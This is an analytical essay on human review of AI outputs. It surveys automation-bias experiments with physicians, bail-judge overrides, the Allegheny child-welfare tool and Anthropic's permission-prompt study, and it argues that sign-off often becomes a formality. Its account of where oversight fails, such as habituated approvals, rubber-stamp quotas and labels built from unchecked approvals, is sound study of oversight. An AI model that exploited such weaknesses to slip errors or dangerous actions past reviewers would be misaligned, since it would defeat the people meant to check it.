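Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. There was no real AI, and the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so the figures can't be used to predict how often radiologists will follow a real system's mistakes.

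In some settings people resist bad advice quite well. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a common way to measure automation bias, by counting how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare members of the US public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0 percent of cases, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent.

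These rates are much lower than the radiologists' results might suggest, but the two experiments measured different things. The cadets had already committed to an answer, so the researchers counted only those who changed it. The radiologists saw the suggestion with the scan, so it could influence them before they formed an opinion. A reviewer who usually sees the AI's output first is in the same position as the radiologists.

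### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI had started to fail. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and used an AI's recommendation to help classify each as normal or abnormal. About 38 percent were final-year medical students, 40 percent were residents, who work under supervision, and 23 percent were more experienced physicians.

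The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its recommendations so that it was right 90 percent of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth and final block, they also paired each recording with a picture of a different heart sound, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

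The participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they overrode 58 percent of the recommendations and accepted 42 percent. If they had guessed at random, they would have overridden about half.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed a decline. Fear can hardly explain why the other 30 did not. They had no stake in the AI's reputation, and spotting a fault would have reflected well on them. A direct question also invites people to say yes, so if anything, 18 is probably too high.

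The participants overrode more than half of the AI's recommendations in the last block, but most did not report that the AI had deteriorated. They could correct an output without drawing a conclusion about the system. These participants had nobody to embarrass, though staff who feared embarrassing someone senior might behave the same way. So a manager who receives many corrections but no warnings about the tool cannot assume that the staff are afraid to give one.

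The experiment differed from ordinary practice in several ways. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real system might fail subtly or only occasionally. The participants could not examine the patient or consult other records, but they also did not face the interruptions and time pressure of a busy clinic. The study found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians, it could easily have missed one.

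### When judging first does not help

Half of the participants classified each recording and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's recommendation, a form of cognitive forcing. They could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. Schlicker and colleagues expected the first group to catch more of the AI's mistakes because they would have their own answers to compare with the AI's.

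The judge-first group did no better overall than the group that saw the AI's recommendation first, and in the last block it did worse, with 52 percent accuracy against 65 percent. The accuracy of its first answers did not decline over the four blocks, so its participants could still classify the sounds as well as before. Their final answers got worse because they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. In the last block, every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

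The difference between the groups is weak evidence because each had only 24 members, their scores varied widely, and the result was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Other experiments have found that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance on AI. It is harder to dismiss the finding that asking people for an independent judgment did not stop them from abandoning it.

The abandoned answers also create a problem for a simple version of the sincere-belief view, in which reviewers agree with the AI because they never looked for themselves. Someone who called a heart sound abnormal, then switched to normal after seeing the AI's answer, had noticed a reason to disagree and believed it, at least briefly. Either the AI changed the reviewer's mind, or the reviewer accepted its answer while still thinking it might be wrong.

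### When doubt turns inward

The confidence ratings suggest that the AI may have changed people's minds by making them doubt their own answers. In the judge-first group, participants' confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led physicians to question themselves when they should have questioned the system.

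This would be a natural response to the AI's advertised accuracy. Suppose a physician working alone is right 80 percent of the time, the AI is right 96 percent of the time as advertised, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 22 percent of the time, and the AI will be right in 86 percent of those disagreements. If the physician takes the 96 percent figure at face value, each disagreement will look like the physician's own mistake.

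The physician could have discovered the problem by counting disagreements. With these figures, two in ten recordings would be normal. When the AI is always wrong, a physician who is right 80 percent of the time will disagree with it on about eight in ten. Someone who treats each disagreement separately may lose confidence eight times without asking why there are so many. The trials gave participants no feedback on who had been right, so they had no easy way to regain their confidence.

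According to earlier work by Lee and Moray, discussed in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people are more likely to follow an automated system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A drop in self-confidence can therefore have the same effect as a rise in trust. A reviewer might even trust an AI less and follow it more often, if their self-confidence had fallen further than their trust. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two other experiments in which doctors accepted an AI's classification of patients over their own evidence.

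Reviewers who come to doubt themselves rather than the AI have few concerns about it to report. They might admit in a confidential survey that they find the work difficult, but they would not call the AI unreliable. Protecting them from punishment would not help much. They would benefit more from learning how often they had been right when they disagreed with the AI.

The finding is only exploratory, and "faster" refers to when the declines became detectable. The total declines were almost the same size, with confidence after seeing the AI's recommendation falling from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03 on five-point scales. A decline in trust would have been harder to detect because participants rated their trust only twice per block, but their confidence after every recording, and because trust ratings varied more from person to person. Tiredness could also have lowered their confidence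 as the session went on.

### Training and voluntary use

Physicians might seem less likely to believe an AI's mistakes if they have studied its weaknesses and can choose whether to consult it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

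Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received some flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20 points in the preprint. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with partly flawed advice.

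The average understates the effect of wrong advice, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the sound recommendations were equally useful to both groups, physicians in the flawed group scored about 28 points lower on the three patients for whom the advice contained errors. Also, only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

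These physicians had to write down reasons for their diagnoses. A physician who submitted the AI's diagnosis while privately rejecting it would have had to argue for it to graders who had no interest in seeing physicians agree with ChatGPT. It seems more likely that most of those who repeated the AI's errors found them convincing.

The trial does not show that the training was useless, since it had no untrained group. Nor does it show that physicians do better without AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk about the research, describes the comparison group as unassisted, but that group had ChatGPT's advice too, without the inserted errors. The trial compared good advice with partly bad advice. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy with 72 AI-trained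 physicians.)

Even if the physicians were sincere, they may have reached their beliefs in different ways. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists overconfidence in technology, leaving mental effort to the AI and a weaker sense of responsibility among the possible causes. The diagnostic scores don't show whether a physician was overconfident or saving effort. An overconfident physician might benefit from seeing examples of the AI's failures, but one who was saving effort might need more time.

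### Approving by habit

A developer who sees the same kind of permission prompt dozens of times a day can answer it almost automatically, whereas a physician writing up a diagnosis has to think about it. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, may explain why users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. Plans appear less often and give the user more to think about.

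Anthropic also ran a seeded-error study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command was only displayed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

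Habituation would produce this decline, but other explanations are possible. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following the same people as they tire. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing at random. If it did not, testers who clicked through prompts quickly could have been more common among those who had seen 50 prompts, and they might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

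The testers also were not working on their own projects. They used the study's test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer whose own files were at risk might have read the prompt more carefully. Some testers may have read it, recognized the danger and reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could be seriously damaged. On the other hand, being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

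Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default, and poor human performance supported that change. The 13.6 percent figure is good evidence that approval prompts can fail badly in a long, repetitive task with little at stake, but it is weaker evidence of how often developers miss dangerous commands in their own work.

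Many developers have openly stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point either turned off approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts off. These users are not hiding any doubts. They may trust the agent, or they may mind the interruptions more than the risk.

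### What reviewers believed when they approved

Most of these experiments recorded people's decisions, so the researchers had to infer their beliefs. Skitka's simulator registered button presses, and Qazi's graders scored written diagnoses. When a participant accepted a wrong recommendation, the researchers usually called it automation bias. But a participant who suspected a mistake and did not think it was worth pursuing could have responded the same way.

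Even a little extra work can make it unclear whether reviewers believe an AI's output or privately doubt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeling data with an AI's help were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. The extra effort may have discouraged them from looking for errors, which would support the view that they sincerely accepted what they saw. Or they may have noticed errors and left them alone, in which case an easier way to object would have revealed their doubts. Participants with a more favorable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors, which fits the sincere-belief view better.

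Schlicker and colleagues came closest to measuring belief, because their participants rated their confidence in every answer. In the last block, the average rating was about 3 out of 5, or "somewhat confident." Someone who accepts the AI's answer but is only somewhat confident in it presumably thinks there is a real chance it is wrong. By that standard, some participants privately doubted answers they approved, although nobody was pressing them to agree. However, the published averages combine accepted and overridden recommendations, so they do not show how confident participants were when they wrongly agreed with the AI.

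Laboratory experiments show that reviewers can approve many errors even without managers, deadlines or reputations to worry about. Those pressures might lead people to hide their doubts at work, so experiments that leave them out cannot measure how much doubt people would hide there.

Anthropic could have used its study to ask testers, in confidence and immediately after their verdict, how likely they thought the output was to be wrong. It published only the total number of testers who approved the dangerous command, which was 910. Some of them presumably never read it, others read it and thought it was safe, and a few may have been worried but approved it anyway.

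## The view that deferring despite doubt is often right

The physicians in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct answers because they trusted an AI that had stopped working. If it had still been 96 percent accurate, as the researchers had told them, deferring to it would usually have been right. So a reviewer who suspects that an output is wrong can still act sensibly by approving it, if they have compared their own record with the AI's and concluded that following it will lead to fewer mistakes.

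If many reviewers reason this way, high approval rates could hide a lot of doubt even in an office where objecting is safe. Encouraging those reviewers to override the AI more often would make decisions worse.

### How strong a doubt has to be

Suppose an output is either right or wrong, reversing a wrong output makes it right and vice versa, and approving a wrong output is as bad as reversing a right one. A reviewer should then reverse an output only if it is probably wrong. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of an error has a serious private doubt, but should still approve the output.

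The same reasoning applies to a whole team. If reviewers override a share s of all outputs, and the AI was wrong in a share p of those, accuracy changes by

s × p − s × (1 − p) = s × (2p − 1)

A team that overrides 10 percent of AI outputs and is right in 30 percent of those overrides lowers accuracy by four percentage points. If it is right in 60 percent of them, it raises accuracy by two points. Cases where the reviewer and the AI agree make no difference. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) likewise studies rules for combining the two judgments that let the final decision differ from the AI's only when the person disagrees with it.

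Accepting a wrong output and overriding a right one often do different amounts of harm. If accepting a wrong output is four times as harmful, an override is justified once the chance of error exceeds 20 percent. A call screener who fears for a child might reasonably set aside a low risk score for this reason, although a needless investigation also harms a family. The case for deference is strongest when both mistakes are about equally serious and the reviewer has no easy way to check the output.

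### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Reviewers could still do well by overriding the AI if they were good at spotting its mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this using 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided whether to release defendants before trial, between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

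It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the court's rota, which effectively assigned judges to cases at random, so the judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them. The researchers estimated how all the defendants below a given risk score would have behaved from how misconduct varied with the share released. This let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Without that adjustment, a judge who simply preferred to release more people would have looked bad at assessing risk.

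On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so they would have made fewer mistakes by deferring, however confident they felt. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They seem to have made better use of information it left out. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a released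 defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants.

A judge would have had trouble knowing which group they belonged to. The two groups had similar years of experience, although the more accurate judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm, but their figures for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of those who did, so a court could not have used the study to decide whose overrides to allow.

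Angelova and colleagues also cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. This is a comparison between managers, so it doesn't show that any particular override was a mistake. Evidence on medical guidelines is mixed. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines for a heart rhythm disorder were not justified by differences in how patients respond to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

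### A trial with the opposite result

Evidence from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favorable to judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 1,900 bail hearings. In a random half of them, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation either to release the person without a deposit or to require cash bail. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they had not seen it and in about 25 percent when they had seen it.

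Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made decisions less accurate, mainly because the algorithm would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

The two studies used different tools in different places and asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues left the recommendations unchanged. An algorithm may be better than a judge at ranking people by risk and still recommend cash bail too often. A reviewer can therefore have good reason to trust a score but not the recommendation that comes with it.

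Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on courts and found mixed results from comparisons of judges with algorithms. They also found little evidence about when overrides help. The bail study therefore gives reason for caution about overrides, but it doesn't prove that judges in general should stop making them.

### Experts alone, AI alone and both together

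A reviewer who always knew when to override an AI would do at least as well with it as either would alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that people working with AI usually fell short of that. Together they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the person, and 0.46 better than the person alone where the person was better.

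In a medical trial from the same year, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed fictional patients. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to a language model and 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it, so the physicians with access could have done much better by copying its answers. But the patients existed only as written descriptions, so the physicians had no examination findings or family history that the model lacked.

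That trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (July 2026) reports results more favorable to reviewers. It tested people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant fails to respond. People working alone were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. People working with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone on most requirements, and they caught the majority of its mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations, but they gained more from the correct ones. A likely reason is that they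 could consult the case documents to see whether a requirement had been met, whereas a physician reading a fictional case cannot look up the diagnosis.

Reviewers also need to know how good their own judgment is. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that AI raised radiologists' average accuracy only from 90.1 to 90.6 percent, but that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more. A radiologist who can tell which doubts are well founded can overrule the AI on those and defer on the rest.

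### What the reviewer knows and the system does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the recorded facts an algorithm uses from two other influences on a judge. One is relevant information that is unavailable to the algorithm, such as a defendant's remorse. The other is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or aspects of a defendant's manner that reveal little about risk. Both can make a judge feel that a score is wrong, but only the relevant information makes the score more likely to be wrong.

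A new fact should raise a reviewer's doubt more the more common it is with wrong outputs than with right ones. Suppose the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one. If the reviewer learns something that is five times as common with wrong outputs as with right ones, the chance of an error rises to about 36 percent, which is still too low to justify overriding the AI. If the fact is 20 times as common, the chance is about 69 percent and the reviewer should override. A reviewer who has only rechecked the information the AI used will seldom have evidence that strong, unless the AI has misread it.

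Some systems leave out important information by design. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a child-protection tool in a large county in the western United States. The tool uses 460 items about a family's history and circumstances but excludes the report that staff are deciding whether to investigate, so anyone who reads that report has information the tool lacks. Even so, the tool's scores predicted which children would be removed from home within two years better than the staff's decisions did. But staff were supposed to decide whether a child was in imminent danger, so that comparison measures them against a different goal.

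### When the Allegheny tool displayed the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers see what reviewers do when they have facts that a system lacks. For well over a year after the county introduced its screening tool in 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, for instance about a family's past contact with the authorities. Staff therefore sometimes saw different scores from those the model would have produced with the right data. Most were close, but some were far off.

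De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had followed incorrect scores less often. Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports that the tool flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to dismiss, but only 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Later outcomes supported these choices, as more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

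However, the fault did not affect families at random. The affected families may have been in more obvious trouble, in which case staff might have investigated them without suspecting the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later ran a stricter analysis that accounted for the type of allegation, the month and the staff member handling the call. Staff were still more likely to investigate families whose displayed scores were too low than families with similar, correctly displayed scores, and the families with scores that were too low were again more likely to receive services.

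The later analysis was less reassuring about mistaken flags. There were only 41, but staff seemed to investigate the reports that had them more often than similar reports without a flag. This is compatible with the earlier figures, since a mistaken flag may have influenced staff less than a correct one and still led to some needless investigations.

The staff had two advantages that many reviewers lack. They could look up the correct records themselves, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The staff also needed only to notice a troubling history that the score didn't reflect, not to predict harm better than the tool in general.

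### The racial gap in Allegheny's decisions

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The county has never let the tool decide by itself.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
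|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The stricter analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which counted reports instead of children, also found a smaller gap with staff involved, at nine points compared with 15 if the tool had decided alone.

Most staff were not trying to narrow the gap. They told Cheng and colleagues that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families, and too little to the allegation itself. In one case, the tool gave the top score of 20 to a family with a long history, but the child was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to dismiss the report because an investigation would achieve nothing.

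A smaller gap does not by itself prove that the decisions were better, since families may differ in how much help they need. The tool would have been more accurate than the staff on the outcomes it was built to predict (51.0 versus 46.5 percent). Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision to dismiss as correct if neither happened.

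The staff said they were trying to judge whether the child was safe now, rather than to predict removals or new reports. They asked whether there was food in the fridge and whether the parents had problems with drugs or alcohol. Investigating a family can also make a removal more likely, so the staff's decisions partly determined the outcomes used to grade them. The figures therefore show that staff would have predicted removals and new reports better by deferring to the tool, but not that they would have protected children better.

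### Acting on a doubt and recording it

Besides overriding an output or accepting it without comment, a reviewer could accept it and record the doubt so that someone else can investigate.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer doubts 100 of the 1,000, and 30 of those are wrong. The organization can approve all 1,000, let the reviewer reverse every output they doubt, or pay for a second check of 100 outputs. For now, assume that the second check is always right.

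| What the organization does | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong outputs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverses the 100 doubted outputs | 30 | 70 | 140 |
| Checks the 100 doubted outputs again | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Checks a random 100 again | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The reviewer is wrong about 70 of the 100 outputs, so reversing them all does more harm than good. But the doubts are useful, because errors are three times as common among the doubted outputs as among outputs in general. If each check takes 20 minutes, finding an error takes 67 minutes on average among the doubted outputs and 200 minutes among random ones.

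Second checkers also make mistakes. If the second checker is right 80 percent of the time, checking the doubted outputs fixes 24 errors and spoils 14 correct outputs, which leaves 90 wrong. At 70 percent, the checker fixes 21 and spoils 21, so the number of errors stays the same. Passing on a doubt helps only if the next person has better information, more time or more skill.

Some reviewers' doubts may be no better than guesses, as most of the bail judges' overrides were. An organization can test this by checking some of the outputs a reviewer doubted and some chosen at random. If both groups have about the same error rate, such as ten per hundred, it can stop paying for checks on that reviewer's doubts.

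Recorded doubts can also reveal a problem that no single case would show. Allegheny's staff often reached sensible decisions despite the faulty scores, but the fault lasted well over a year. If they had regularly noted why a score looked wrong, someone might have noticed sooner that the tool was missing families' histories. Overrides alone would not have shown this, because staff also overrode scores for reasons unrelated to missing data.

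An organization that lets reviewers only approve or reject will have no record of these doubts, even if nobody is afraid to object, because a sensible reviewer who thinks an output has a 30 percent chance of being wrong will approve it.

### When approvals become training data

Developers can use reviewers' verdicts as labels, which mark outputs as good for training. Training on these labels makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones reviewers approved.

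If the reviewer in the example approves all 100 doubted outputs and the developer treats approval as a mark of quality, training will reward 30 wrong outputs that the reviewer doubted and 70 that the reviewer did not. The developer could do little about those 70, but could have checked the other 30 or set them aside if the reviewer had recorded the doubts. Instead, the data contain 1,000 approvals and no sign that the reviewer was less sure about some than others.

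Reversing the labels on the 100 doubted outputs would raise the number of wrong labels from 100 to 140, because training would then penalize 70 correct outputs and still reward the 70 errors that nobody doubted. If the developer knew about the doubts and left those 100 outputs out, 70 of the remaining 900 labels would be wrong, or about 8 percent instead of 10. But that would discard 70 good examples, possibly from the difficult cases where they would help training most. A reliable second check would keep the good examples and correct the 30 errors.

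If reviewers approve all 1,000 outputs, measuring accuracy by approvals makes the AI appear 100 percent accurate, although it is right only 90 percent of the time. If managers then give reviewers the 100 percent figure, reviewers will have even more reason to defer, and their next approvals will seem to confirm it.

Research on bail has a similar difficulty because judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. When an organization approves an output and never checks it, the approval may be its only evidence of the output's quality. A reviewer who sees a 30 percent chance of error may be right to let the output stand, but the organization should still want to know that estimate.

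## The view that sign-off is a formality by design

A reviewer's estimate of the chance of error is useful only to an organization that wants to know how good its outputs are. Some organizations mainly need a signature, because a law or a customer requires a person to approve each output. A reviewer can sign while doubting the output or without opening it, so for this purpose it hardly matters whether reviewers hide doubts, believe the AI or sensibly defer to it.

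Budgets and workloads are more likely than anyone's beliefs to show that sign-off is a formality by design. Suppose a company gives a reviewer 400 outputs to approve in an eight-hour day, and reading the evidence behind one output takes ten minutes. The reviewer has an average of 72 seconds per output and could read the evidence for at most 48. Whoever set the quota, knowingly or not, made it impossible for the reviewer to check most of the outputs.

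### Procedures kept apart from the work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organizations adopt many departments, job titles and procedures because regulators, funders and the public expect them, even when they bear little relation to how people do the work. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and often money, whether or not they improve the work. Following every procedure strictly could disrupt the work, so organizations keep their formal procedures separate from what people actually do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection and assume that their staff act in good faith. They also prefer goals that are easy to certify, so a hospital counts the patients it treated rather than those it cured.

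A lender required to have a person approve every AI credit decision could appoint reviewers, write a procedure and keep a log of approvals while the software continues to make the decisions. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The reviewers may assume that engineers tested the software thoroughly, and the engineers may assume that the reviewers will catch whatever the tests missed.

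An audit might not expose the problem. Michael Power, who studies accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread through British public life partly because it reassured people. Auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organization's own system for controlling it. An auditor at the lender could confirm that every decision had a named approver with a current training certificate without finding out whether the approvals were right.

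Neither theory was about AI, but Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe much the same thing, which they call "fictional human oversight": people supposedly supervise a process, but the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgment. They don't estimate how common it is.

In recruiting, software often ranks the candidates and a recruiter makes the choice. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, cannot remember anyone in 20 years in the industry asking recruiters to show how they had decided on a candidate. Employers tracked only how fast recruiters worked. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with decoupling.

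Other organizations clearly want the reviewer's judgment. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading. A company that needed only completed forms would have little reason to object. OpenAI uses the grades to train its models, so a careless grade harms its own product. By contrast, a lender that wrongly turns down an applicant may never learn of the mistake, and most of the harm falls on the applicant. Review is more likely to become a formality when an outsider demands it and other people suffer from the errors.

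### Who takes the blame

A signature can be valuable to an organization even if the review behind it catches nothing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explained why in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

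One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether it had been commanded to close. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them rather than on the control room's designers.

The reviewer with 72 seconds per output is in a similar position. If one of the 400 approvals turns out to be a disaster, the log will show the reviewer's name beside it. A reviewer without time to check can't respond to the prospect of blame by being more careful, only by objecting more often, which has drawbacks of its own.

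Ben Green objects to the policies themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policy documents and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, for reasons such as automation bias. The policies therefore give false reassurance, making flawed tools seem acceptable and letting agencies and vendors pass responsibility to frontline staff.

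Suppose a tool would wrongly refuse 5 percent of applications for a benefit, and legislators would not accept more than 2 percent. The vendor points out that a caseworker will review every refusal. The legislators assume that caseworkers will catch four errors in five, which would bring the rate down to 1 percent, and they approve the tool. If the caseworkers catch only one in ten, the rate is 4.5 percent. The review slightly reduces the tool's errors, but the promise of it led legislators to approve a tool they would otherwise have rejected. Whether applicants are worse off depends on how many mistakes caseworkers made before they had the tool.

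Green would instead require an agency first to justify using the tool at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. Sterz and colleagues take the criticism seriously but think it premature to dismiss human oversight. They cite cases in which people caught a system's errors, including call screeners in Allegheny County who often recognized faulty scores. Green's proposal would allow oversight in such cases, since an agency could use them as its evidence.

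### What a real review requires

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by four conditions, and a reviewer must meet all of them to a degree that suits the task.

The first condition is causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or the office routinely ignores objections. The reviewer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognize a risk and what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. A reviewer can lose it through exhaustion, or because the job is too dull for a normal person to stay focused.

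The remaining condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risks. A reviewer who meets the other conditions might still be lazy or prejudiced, or have another duty that conflicts with reducing the risks. For example, a hiring manager who has to prevent unfairness may also have to invite only the strongest candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker, the manager can't do both well.

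In this framework, time matters through its effect on the other conditions, so it is not a separate one. A rushed reviewer learns less about each case, and one with a split second to press a button may have no real power to stop anything.

Organizations can document some of these conditions far more easily than they can create them. The table applies the framework to an ordinary office and adds a row for time.

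| Condition | What an organization can show on paper | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A job description that permits overrides | Past overrides that took effect |
| Epistemic access | A training certificate and a login for the case files | Reviewers who open the files and can explain their decisions |
| Self-control | A schedule with regular breaks | Error detection that holds up late in a shift |
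| Fitting intentions | A signed code of conduct | Targets and promotions that do not reward agreement |
| Time | An average time per case | Enough time for the hardest cases |

Paperwork comes closest to satisfying the condition of causal power, because a written rule can give someone authority. A certificate may reflect real training, but it doesn't show that reviewers have read the file they are signing off. No document can make a reviewer attentive or well motivated.

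Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. By that definition, Elish's moral crumple zones are people who take the blame for outcomes they were not responsible for. An organization that wants to hold a reviewer responsible would first have to give that person the means to do the job.

### Laws that apply only without a human

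Lawmakers have tried to distinguish real review from a signature, partly because some laws give organizations a reason to fake review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", a company could try to escape the rule by having an employee sign each decision.

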